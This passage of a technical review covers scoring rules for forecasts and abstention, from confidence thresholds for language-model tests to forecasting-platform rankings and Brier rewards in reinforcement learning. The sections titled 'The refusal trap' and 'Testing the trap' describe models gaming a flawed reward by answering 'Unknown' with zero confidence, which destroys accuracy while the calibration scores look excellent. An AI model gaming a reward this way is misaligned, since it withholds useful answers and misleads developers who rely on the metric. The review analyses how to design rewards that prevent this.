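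The original rule also needs much less information than a Brier score. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a probability is above an 80% threshold, it doesn't matter whether it is 88% or 96%. A developer can therefore build a system that declines correctly without estimating exact probabilities.

But the rule works only if the system's confidence falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes refusing because a case is ambiguous from refusing because it is unlike anything in the training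 data. For unfamiliar cases, developers can add a separate filter that runs before the model and doesn't rely on the model's confidence.

### Stating a confidence threshold

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose a similar rule for tests of language models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can never lower the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. They argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

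Under their proposal, the instructions state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability b of being right expects

b − (1 − b) × t/(1 − t)

which equals (b − t)/(1 − t). Answering therefore pays exactly when b is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of zero removes the penalty and brings back ordinary grading.

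Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers in a similar way and told candidates the rule. Kalai and colleagues think stating the rule is important. If the penalty is secret, a bold model scores best when the penalty is low and a cautious one when it is high. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can be best at every threshold by changing which questions it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking for probabilities.

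Others use the same rule on different scales. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes a later version by Kalai and colleagues that gives t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. With a threshold of 75%, the scores are:

| Version | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
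|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule (a cost, so lower is better) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Later version, as Moon describes it | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

All four versions give the same incentive. The later version by Kalai and colleagues is simply 1 minus Chow's cost.

Researchers have chosen other thresholds. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score above 70% confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, subtracts 4 points for a wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 80%. The systems are not told about the penalty, because the test is meant to measure how cautious they are as sold. The ranking therefore depends partly on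 how well each system's usual caution matches an 80% threshold.

Averaging such a score equally over all thresholds gives a Brier score, as it did with the costs of acting on a forecast. If a forecaster names one answer with confidence p, the question counts as answered at thresholds below p and as declined at thresholds above it. If a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t at threshold t, the average is p − p²/2 when the answer is right and −p²/2 when it is wrong, which is half the one-guess score for open-ended questions.

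A score at a single threshold tests only one of these decisions. It is proper but not strictly proper, because at a threshold of 75%, models with beliefs of 76% and 99% should both answer, and they get the same score if they are right.

### Whether models follow the threshold

Moon tested whether language models act on a stated threshold, using 12 versions of small open models and 1,000 short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than if they had abstained every time. When they had to answer every question, they got 35% to 61% of them right, so most should have abstained often.

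On half of the questions, Moon also varied the wording. At the 75% threshold, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more. Offering the option to abstain therefore affected the models' responses much more than changing the stakes did.

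Larger models may follow the threshold better. Moon reports that in later tests by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. All four still scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon then applied the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a calibrated probability, and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. This method kept 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50% it clearly beat the instruction to answer or abstain, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of. The calibration also depended on the questions used to fit it. When Moon fitted it to one set of questions and applied it to another, at 75% the method did worse than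 always abstaining.

### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that threshold scores ignore how a model divides its doubt. In one example, two models give the right answer, C, the same probability:

| | A | B | C (right) | D | "I don't know" | Burns's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.188 |
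| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | 0.116 |

Burns considers the second model more trustworthy because most of its doubt went to "I don't know" instead of to wrong answers. The Distributional Correctness Score is

(p_c − P_W) × (1 − p_IDK)

where p_c is the probability on the correct answer, P_W is the total on wrong answers and p_IDK is the probability on "I don't know". Higher is better. The score runs from 1, for certainty in the right answer, to −1, for certainty in wrong ones. Putting everything on "I don't know" scores 0, and putting part of the probability there pulls the score toward 0. A tester can also give different weights to p_c and P_W.

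A Brier score can make the same distinction, depending on how it treats the probability placed on "I don't know". If that probability counts as unassigned, as in the open-ended score, the first model gets 0.47 and the second gets 0.61 (higher is better). If "I don't know" counts as a fifth outcome that never happens, the sum-form losses are 0.529 and 0.537, so the first model does slightly better.

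The Distributional Correctness Score is not proper, and Burns did not intend it to be. Suppose a forecaster believes their best answer has probability b, and puts a total of m on answers and the rest on "I don't know". They do best to put all of m on that one answer. The first factor then has an expected value of m(2b − 1), and the second factor is m, so the expected score is

m²(2b − 1)

If b is above 50%, this is highest when m is 1. If b is below 50%, it is highest when m is 0. The best report is therefore always complete certainty or complete abstention. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster with a 60% belief expects these scores:

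| Report | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100% on the favorite | 0.20 |
| 60% on the favorite, 40% on "I don't know" | 0.072 |
| 60% on the favorite, 40% on the other answer (honest) | 0.04 |
| 100% on "I don't know" | 0 |

A forecaster who maximizes this score reveals only their favorite answer and whether its probability is above 50%, just as they would under confidence-threshold scoring at 50%. Different weights move the threshold, but the best report is still all or nothing. The score may still describe how a model divides its probability if the model hasn't been optimized for that score.

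Asking a model for honest probabilities makes sense even when the answer to a question is a settled fact, although Burns argues that it makes little sense. The model can be uncertain about the fact, and a tester can check whether answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The proof that the Brier score is proper also requires only that the forecaster has beliefs, not that the outcome is random.

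Burns added an "I don't know" option to 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative score. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. Averaged over all 12 benchmarks, the models scored between −0.216 and −0.079, so a program that always chose "I don't know" would have scored higher than all six.

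Burns takes the negative scores as a sign of overconfidence, but they also depend on the number of possible answers. A model that splits its probability evenly among the answers and puts none on "I don't know" scores 0 with two answers, −0.5 with four and −0.8 with ten. Every model scored slightly above zero on COPA and PIQA, which have two answers per question. The lowest average, −0.45, was on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten answers per question and is also harder.

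The score reflected some abstention that accuracy did not. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had an accuracy of 0% on COPA but a score of 0.029, which Burns attributes to a failure to follow the multiple-choice format. The score could be positive only if the right answer had a higher probability than the wrong one on some questions. Since the right answer never had the highest probability, "I don't know" must have had it on those questions.

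### Learning beliefs or preventing harmful answers

A strictly proper score is better for learning everything a forecaster believes, as long as the default is no better than the score for a uniform forecast. If the default is 0.1875, an honest forecaster leaves a blank whenever they believe the chance is between 25% and 75%. A road crew that salts at a 10% chance of ice can still act on the blank, because it implies a chance of at least 25%, but someone who acts at 50% can't tell from it whether to act.

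When a forecaster reports a probability, each user can apply their own threshold. For this reason, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, use a proper score to train a small model that makes decisions inside other software. A threshold score sets the same threshold for everybody. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from a mistake, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

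The argument for rewarding abstention is strongest when people will see an answer without a probability and act on it. A model that assigns a 40% probability to a drug dose should not state the dose as fact, even if it could report that probability accurately. Stating probabilities can also be awkward in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 1/365 to its answer about someone's birthday. Threshold scoring, unlike the Brier score, does not require a stated probability.

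The two aims are compatible if the model gives a probability for every question. A tester can grade the probabilities with the Brier score, and a developer can then show users only the answers whose probabilities are above a suitable threshold. Moon's results suggest the developer would need to calibrate the probabilities on questions similar to those users ask.

A high confidence threshold can hide the most important information in forecasts of rare dangers. A forecaster who thinks a flood has a 10% chance is 90% sure there won't be one, so at a threshold of 75% they do best to answer "no flood". That answer will usually be right, but a town that should prepare at a risk of 1% needs to know that the forecaster put the risk at 10%.

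## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Averaging a forecaster's scores over only the questions they answered gives the same result as scoring each missing forecast at the forecaster's own average. The method therefore sets a default score even if the scorer never chooses one. Someone who averages 0.04 on the questions they answered is in effect given 0.04 on the rest.

Suppose Carol answers four yes-or-no questions and Dan answers only the two easy ones:

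| Question | Carol's probability for what happened | Carol's score | Dan's probability for what happened | Dan's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Easy 2 | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Hard 1 | 70% | 0.09 | None | None |
| Hard 2 | 40% | 0.36 | None | None |
| Average | | 0.1175 | | 0.04 |

Dan's average is about a third of Carol's, although Carol did better on the two questions they both answered. If the scorer had entered 0.25 for each of Dan's missing forecasts, he would have averaged 0.145 and come second.

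Forecasters who know that only answered questions count have a reason to skip hard ones. Another answer improves the expected average only if its expected loss is below the average of the others. A forecaster who averages 0.04 can improve their expected average by skipping any question to which they assign a probability between about 4% and 96%. Each skipped question lowers the expected average, which makes the next hardest question worth skipping too. The forecaster gets the best expected average by answering only the question they are surest about.

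### Comparing forecasters on shared questions

Scoring Carol and Dan only on the questions they both answered would put Carol ahead. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to software for evaluating forecasts, describes a function that makes this comparison for each pair of models. In its example of disease forecasts, one model predicted deaths but not cases, so the function compares it with the others only on deaths.

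Questions that everyone answered are harder to find when there are more forecasters. If 20 forecasters each answer a random 90% of the questions, any two of them share about 81%, but all 20 share only about 12%. Comparing forecasters in pairs keeps more of the data, but the results can be circular. For example, Ann can beat Ben on the one question they share, Ben can beat Cal on another, and Cal can beat Ann on a third.

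The method assumes that the shared questions are a fair sample of the rest. A football expert can exploit this by skipping every economics question, because the scorer will then compare the expert with everyone else on football alone.

### Scores relative to other forecasters

A relative score subtracts other people's score on the same question from the forecaster's own, so answering easy questions gives no advantage. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ranks people by relative score, which its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines as the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's median score, both in sum form. A forecaster who scores 0.18 when the median is 0.32 gets −0.14, and lower is better. In a competition, the site adds up the relative scores and gives 0 for any question the forecaster skipped.

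Skipping a question therefore has the same effect as matching the median, so forecasters improve their expected score by answering whenever they expect to beat it. This holds because the site adds the scores instead of averaging them. Someone who expects to beat the median by 0.10 on one question and 0.02 on another has an expected total advantage of 0.12 from answering both. With averaging, the second answer would reduce their expected advantage from 0.10 to 0.06.

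A relative score depends on who else answered. A score of 0.09 is 0.16 better than the 0.25 of a crowd of novices, but 0.05 worse than the 0.04 of a crowd of specialists. Forecasters can therefore improve their relative scores by choosing questions that attract weak competition.

Forecasters can also create the weak competition themselves. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. For example, if ten people give an event a 70% chance and it happens, each scores 0.09. If one of them adds three puppets that forecast 10%, the other 12 accounts average 0.27, which puts her 0.18 ahead of them. If the event does not happen, she falls 0.12 behind, but because she believes it has a 70% chance, she expects to gain 0.09 on average. The puppets also make the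 crowd's combined forecast worse, which harms the people who use it.

The median is harder to manipulate than the average, and in this example it stays at 0.09 with three puppets. The median also gives less credit for copying the crowd. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site's combined forecast is better than most of the individual forecasts in it, so copying it usually beats the average participant. Many tournament questions on Metaculus therefore hide the combined forecast at first.

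Researchers also use relative scores. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 forecasts from ACE, a tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They compared each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. This adjusts for timing as well as difficulty, because someone who forecasts late, when more is known, is compared with people who also knew more.

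Some researchers also divide by how widely the scores vary. In the SAGE study, Benjamin and colleagues rescaled the scores for each question and day to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This keeps a few questions with widely spread scores from dominating the results. But the rescaled score is not proper, because the spread depends on the outcome. If half of a large crowd forecasts 5% and the other half forecasts 15%, the standard deviation of their scores is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes errors count nine times as much when the event does not happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would then get the best expected score by reporting about 1%. Benjamin and colleagues avoided this incentive by basing prizes on ordinary Brier scores.

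### Adjusting for estimated difficulty

ForecastBench releases a new set of questions every two weeks, so it has to compare models that answered different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes its difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which reduces the penalty for doing badly on hard questions and the credit for doing well on easy ones.

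For questions generated from datasets, ForecastBench estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each score as the sum of a number for the question and a number for the forecaster, with the numbers chosen to best fit all the scores. In the earlier example, Dan was 0.03 worse than Carol on both shared questions. Under the model, he would also have been 0.03 worse on the hard ones, scoring 0.12 and 0.39. His estimated average over all four questions is 0.1475, worse than Carol's 0.1175.

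This method can compare forecasters who have no questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters share none, so the comparison relies on other models that link the two sets. If a linking model was 0.02 worse than the superforecasters on the first set and 0.01 worse than GPT-4.5 on the second, then GPT-4.5 is estimated to be 0.01 worse than the superforecasters. Every link adds error, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. As of July 2026, it planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026.

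Market questions on the main leaderboard don't need these links, because each has a market price. ForecastBench measures a question's difficulty by the Brier score of its market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts that from the forecaster's score.

Both methods assume that a forecaster's advantage is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that it differs. Compared with the market, the average entrant did best on questions with prices near 50% and worst on those with prices near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Entrants can see the prices in advance, so if they were free to choose their questions, they could improve their adjusted scores by answering only those priced near 50%. The requirement to answer at least 95% of the questions mostly prevents this.

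The superforecasters answered a different mix of market questions from the AI systems, but Dominus estimated that correcting for this would improve the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. The effect was small because strong forecasters' advantage varied less with the market price.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested several methods on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus reports how closely each method's ranking matched the true one, where 1 would be a perfect match:

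| Method | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.64 |

The results are good evidence against ranking people by plain averages when they answered different questions. The evidence that the difficulty-adjusted score works better than the peer score is weaker, because the gap between those two is smaller and may depend on how the institute simulated the forecasters.

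Another approach is item response theory (IRT), which is used in educational testing to estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability together. *An IRT forecasting model* (2017) applies it to forecasting and notes that an ordinary score gives the same credit for a forecast about a match between the best and worst teams in a league as for one about two evenly matched teams.

### Forecasts that change over time

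Many questions stay open for weeks, and forecasters can revise their answers. Platforms usually calculate a score for every day and average the daily scores. If a forecaster doesn't submit a new forecast on a given day, their last one still counts.

Metaculus gives an example of a question that is open for five days and resolves "yes". Its baseline score, on which higher is better, is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. The forecaster starts on the second day:

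| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | None | 40% | 70% | 70% (carried forward) | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | 49 | 49 | 68 | 27 |

Leaving out the days before the first forecast would create the same problem as leaving out unanswered questions. A forecaster could wait until the last day, when the answer is nearly certain, and get an excellent average. Good Judgment Open leaves out these days when it calculates the Brier score shown on a user's profile, but not when it ranks people. It also doesn't let users withdraw a forecast, since they could otherwise delete the ones that were going badly.

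For rankings, Good Judgment Open multiplies the relative score by the share of days on which the person had a forecast. Someone who beats the median by 0.10 but has a forecast on only 40% of the days gets −0.04 instead of −0.10. This assumes that they would have matched the median on the other days. It also helps weak forecasters, because someone who is 0.10 worse than the median gets only 0.04 if they join late and cover 40% of the days. Coverage weighting would make no sense for a raw Brier score, because missing days would improve the score. For example, a score of 0.20 at half coverage would become 0.10.

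Weighting every day equally may still undervalue early forecasts. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) argue in *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* that a good forecast is both accurate and timely, and that the score used by Good Judgment Open does not account enough for timing.

### Questions that close early

Daily averaging can also give an honest forecast a higher expected loss than a dishonest one if the question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question runs for up to ten days, and the forecaster believes there is a 50% chance that the event will happen at the end of the first day and no chance that it will happen later. If it happens, the first day's forecast p is the only one, and the average loss is (1 − p)². If it does not, the forecaster can say 0% for the other nine days, and the average loss is p²/10. The expected loss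 is lowest when p is about 91%, although the forecaster believes the chance is 50%.

Metaculus fixes this by averaging over the full scheduled period and entering 0 for the days after an early resolution. Each day then has the same weight whatever happens, and the best report is again 50%. The rules of Good Judgment Open describe no such correction. The site averages scores over the days on which a forecast was active, and a question normally closes when the event occurs. Forecasters there therefore have some reason to exaggerate the chance of events that could happen early.

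### FutureSim's time-weighted and peer scores

FutureSim's time-weighted score averages an agent's daily scores on each question, counting days without a forecast as 0, then adds up these averages and multiplies the total by 100. The number of days in each average depends on when the question resolves, so the problem of early closing can arise here too.

When several agents share a simulation, Goel and colleagues replace each daily score with a peer score. This is the agent's score minus the average score of the other agents that have a forecast on the question that day. If no other agent has one, they subtract nothing. Suppose a question runs for 40 days. One agent makes a forecast on day 1 that scores 0.5 each day, and the only other agent makes a forecast with the same daily score on day 21. The first agent gets 25 points and the second gets −25.

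By this formula, an agent without a forecast gets 0 minus the others' average. It loses 0.2 on a day when the others average 0.2, but gains 0.1 on a day when they average −0.1. Such gains could easily happen, since several FutureSim agents had negative averages in the single-agent runs. On Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, a person without a forecast gets a relative score of 0 however the others do.

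Goel and colleagues let agents skip questions because they want to be able to add many more questions, and because people also have to choose what to work on. An agent that chooses questions well can therefore earn a better score than an equally accurate agent that chooses less well.

### The rules on three platforms

| | Scoring rule | Question with no forecast | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Market price or 50% entered as the forecast | Not possible within a round |
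| Metaculus tournaments | Logarithmic score, relative to others | 0 | 0 for each missed period |
| Good Judgment Open competitions | Brier score in sum form, relative to the median | 0 | Relative score multiplied by the share of days covered |

ForecastBench avoids most timing problems by giving everyone the same deadline. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that entrants receive 500 questions at the start of a day and must submit their forecasts by the end of it. Dominus gives 50% as the default for market questions too, which conflicts with the organizers' account.

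Metaculus ranks tournament participants by the sum of their peer scores. A peer score is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and everyone else's. If three people assigned probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40% to the outcome that occurred, their peer scores are about 49, 6 and −55. The scores on a question always add up to zero. In its summer 2026 tournament for bots, Metaculus let new entrants join at any time with 0 points, which put them in the middle of the leaderboard.

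Metaculus tournament prizes are proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Someone with 200 points receives four times as much as someone with 100, which encourages people to answer many questions and to start early. Metaculus says the best strategy for strong forecasters is still essentially to be honest if the tournament has enough independent questions, but it concedes that people with totals near zero might win slightly more by exaggerating.

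The latest rules on Good Judgment Open's page, dated June 2024, use a separate version of the Brier score for questions with ordered outcomes.

### Calibration and resolution across different topics

Murphy's decomposition needs a base rate, which is easy to define if every question is about rain. In a tournament, the first listed outcome might be a candidate on one question and a range of oil prices on the next, so the frequency of "the first outcome" has no useful meaning. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) adapts the decomposition to such questions.

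Merkle and Hartman first average the daily scores within each question and then average across questions, so a question that is open for a year counts no more than one that is open for a week. To give every question the same number of outcomes, they add imaginary outcomes that have zero probability and never happen. They then shuffle the order of the outcomes within each question, calculate the calibration error and resolution, and repeat this many times. The Brier score is the same for every order, but the calibration error and resolution vary, so they report the average of each.

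They tested this on four forecasting systems from ACE, each of which had made daily forecasts on the same 76 questions:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.353 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.349 |
| Calibration error | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Resolution | 0.607 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.553 |

Systems 1 and 4 had similar Brier scores for different reasons. System 1 had the best resolution and the worst calibration, while System 4 had the reverse. Correcting System 1's probabilities might have made it the best of the four. Merkle and Hartman also give ranges for the differences between systems, but these show only how much the results depend on the order of the outcomes, not how much they would change with different questions.

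The method requires all forecasters to answer the same questions at the same times. Merkle and Hartman write that it cannot directly handle forecasters who choose their own questions. They suggest either filling in the missing forecasts first or using a statistical model designed for incomplete data.

Filling in uniform forecasts for skipped questions would distort the results. On yes-or-no questions, shuffling the outcomes gives each one a 50% chance of coming first, so a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated and has no resolution. If a forecaster skipped half of the questions and never said 50% on the others, these added forecasts would halve both their calibration error and their resolution, making them look better calibrated simply because they had answered fewer questions.

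## Using the Brier score to train language models

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model as well as to grade its forecasts. They have the model forecast events whose outcomes they know but the model doesn't, score the forecasts, and adjust the model to make forecasts like the better-scoring ones more common. Flaws in the rule matter more in training than in a tournament, because training can turn a rare exploit into the model's normal behavior.

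### How a score becomes a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A program gives each of the model's outputs a number, called the reward, and changes the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Lower Brier scores are better, so for yes-or-no questions developers use the negative of the score, −(p − y)², as the reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, compares several answers to the same question. The model might answer eight times, writing out its reasoning each time. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The program gives each answer a reward and subtracts the group's average reward to get the answer's "advantage". Training then makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Levy's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based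 Event Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a model that solves a hard problem once in 32 attempts, where training strongly reinforces the reasoning in the successful attempt.

Suppose a model makes four forecasts of rain for a day when the true chance is 70%:

| Forecast | Advantage if it rains | Advantage if it stays dry | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |
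| 70% | 0.065 | −0.035 | 0.035 |
| 60% | −0.005 | 0.095 | 0.025 |
| 40% | −0.205 | 0.295 | −0.055 |

Training reinforces the 90% forecast most if it rains and the 40% forecast most if it stays dry. The correct forecast of 70% gets the highest reward only on average, over many similar questions. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't affect this, because it changes all four rewards by the same amount.

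Levy tested how much this randomness hinders learning, using grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, a small model earned rewards for giving the right number. In a noisy version, Levy treated the right number as a percentage chance, drew an outcome of 0 or 100 at random, and rewarded the model for answering close to that outcome. Of two noisy runs, one ended closer to the performance of a model trained on the exact answers, and the other to that of a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

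Levy therefore trained forecasters on market prices instead of outcomes, using the 512 most traded Polymarket questions. The price is less random than a single outcome, but a model trained on it also learns the market's mistakes. Levy's 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to the market prices than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5, but this does not show that it would have predicted the events better.

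Another way to reduce the noise is to ask questions that are hard to get right by luck. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that reasons badly has about an even chance of favoring the right answer to a yes-or-no question. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions, its average one-guess score on their validation questions rose from −0.009 to 0.086. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. But the open-ended training did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so part of the difference may come from practice on the same kind of question as those in the validation set.

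### The refusal trap

The plain Brier reward is safe for yes-or-no questions because the question fixes the event. It fails when the model chooses an answer and also states a confidence c that the answer is right. The reward is then

−(c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability q of being right and the model states c = q, the expected reward is −q(1 − q). This is zero when the answer is certain to be right, but also when it is certain to be wrong.

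A model can therefore earn the maximum reward on every question by answering "banana" with 0% confidence. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence works equally well if the grader marks it wrong. If a model is 90% sure of the right answer and gives it with 90% confidence, its expected reward is −0.09, which is less than the 0 it would get for refusing. The rule that Chi and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions has the same weakness, but there it only distorts a test, whereas in training it can destroy the model's ability to answer.

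Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a repair in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which is to add 1 to the reward when the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues note that this gives the same reward as their one-guess score, 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes q², which rises with the chance of being right:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected plain Brier reward | Expected reward with the bonus |
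|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The bonus does not depend on c, so it gives the model no reason to misstate its confidence.

### How large the bonus has to be

With a bonus of b for a right answer, the expected reward for honest confidence is

bq − q(1 − q) = q(q − (1 − b))

This is negative whenever q is below 1 − b. With a bonus of 0.5, for example, a refusal with 0% confidence scores better than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. A bonus of 1 is the smallest that removes the incentive to refuse at every level of confidence.

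In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive a general test. A proper rule is safe if a right answer with confidence near zero earns at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. The plain Brier reward fails because a right answer at 0% earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Adding a bonus of 1 for right answers makes both earn 0, so the rule passes.

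The log score is harder to repair, because the loss for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. No fixed bonus is enough unless the developer also sets a minimum confidence. With a bonus of 1, refusing has a better expected score than answering whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the lowest confidence a model could state was about 0.5%, so a bonus of about 5.3 would have been enough.

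Tan and colleagues also prove that every safe reward is a weighted total of threshold scores, possibly with an extra bonus for right answers. These scores use the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

### Testing the trap

Tan and colleagues trained small language models with different rewards on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two of the texts at random, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. Qwen 2.5 3B had the following accuracy after training:

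| Questions | Rewarded for accuracy alone | Plain Brier reward | Brier reward with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 0.01% | 66.8% |
| DeepMath-103K | 42.4% | 0.01% | 40.6% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.00% | 65.0% |
| HotpotQA, modified | 42.0% | 0.00% | 41.7% |

Under the plain Brier reward, Qwen 3 4B's accuracy also fell, from 31.5% to 1.0% on the modified HotpotQA and from 32.7% to 0.6% on DeepMath-103K. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is refusing to answer or deliberately answering wrongly, but Tan and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 3B sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0 at the end of training.

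The useless models had excellent Brier scores. On BigMath, the model trained with the plain reward answered almost nothing correctly, but its confidences had a Brier score of 0.0002, compared with 0.15 for the model trained with the bonus. A developer who looked only at Brier scores would have chosen the model trained with the plain reward.

The bonus also kept most of the benefit of training for calibration. When Tan and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone on BigMath, the model's average confidence was 32 percentage points above its accuracy. With the Brier reward and the bonus, the gap was 2.4 points, and the model lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. The same reward worked less well on HotpotQA, where it left average confidence 12 points too high.

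A bonus that is too small can cause damage that is harder to notice. Tan and colleagues tested a reward equivalent to a bonus of 0.5, under which a model should refuse below 50% confidence. On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 3B lost the most, in proportion, on the hardest questions:

| Texts removed | Rewarded for accuracy alone | Bonus equivalent to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two irrelevant texts | 62.7% | 53.0% |
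| One relevant and one irrelevant text | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| Both relevant texts | 21.0% | 9.6% |

The model's overall accuracy was 28.6% after reinforcement learning, compared with about 42% for models trained with the safe rewards. Without that comparison, the training would have seemed to help slightly, because accuracy was 27.9% just before it.

However, an incentive to refuse does not guarantee that a model will learn to refuse. With the same reward, Qwen 2.5 3B kept almost all of its accuracy on BigMath, even on the hard problems, where it was right only about a third of the time. On DeepMath-103K, its accuracy fell to 0.02%. Training can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so the result may depend on whether it happens to try refusing early in training. Tan and colleagues leave this question for later work.

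### Weak rewards for hard questions

Even with a bonus of 1, a model gains little reward for improving its answers to hard questions. If it reports its true chance q of being right, its expected reward is q², which rises slowly when q is small. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, whereas raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875.

Chandak and colleagues suspected that this would discourage their model from exploring possible answers. They compared three rewards while developing OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast, and tested each on 207 open-ended questions from July 2025:

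| Reward | Result on the validation questions |
|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | Poor calibration and a negative average one-guess score |
| One-guess score alone | Good one-guess score, with a smaller gain in accuracy |
| Accuracy plus the one-guess score | Highest accuracy, with an equally good one-guess score |

A reward for accuracy alone ignores the stated confidence, so nothing in training discourages a model from saying 100%.

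In about 40% of its outputs, the model trained on the one-guess score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. Adding the reward for accuracy reduced this share to about 4%. The combined reward in effect doubles the bonus for a right answer from 1 to 2, so it remains safe and still favors honest confidence.

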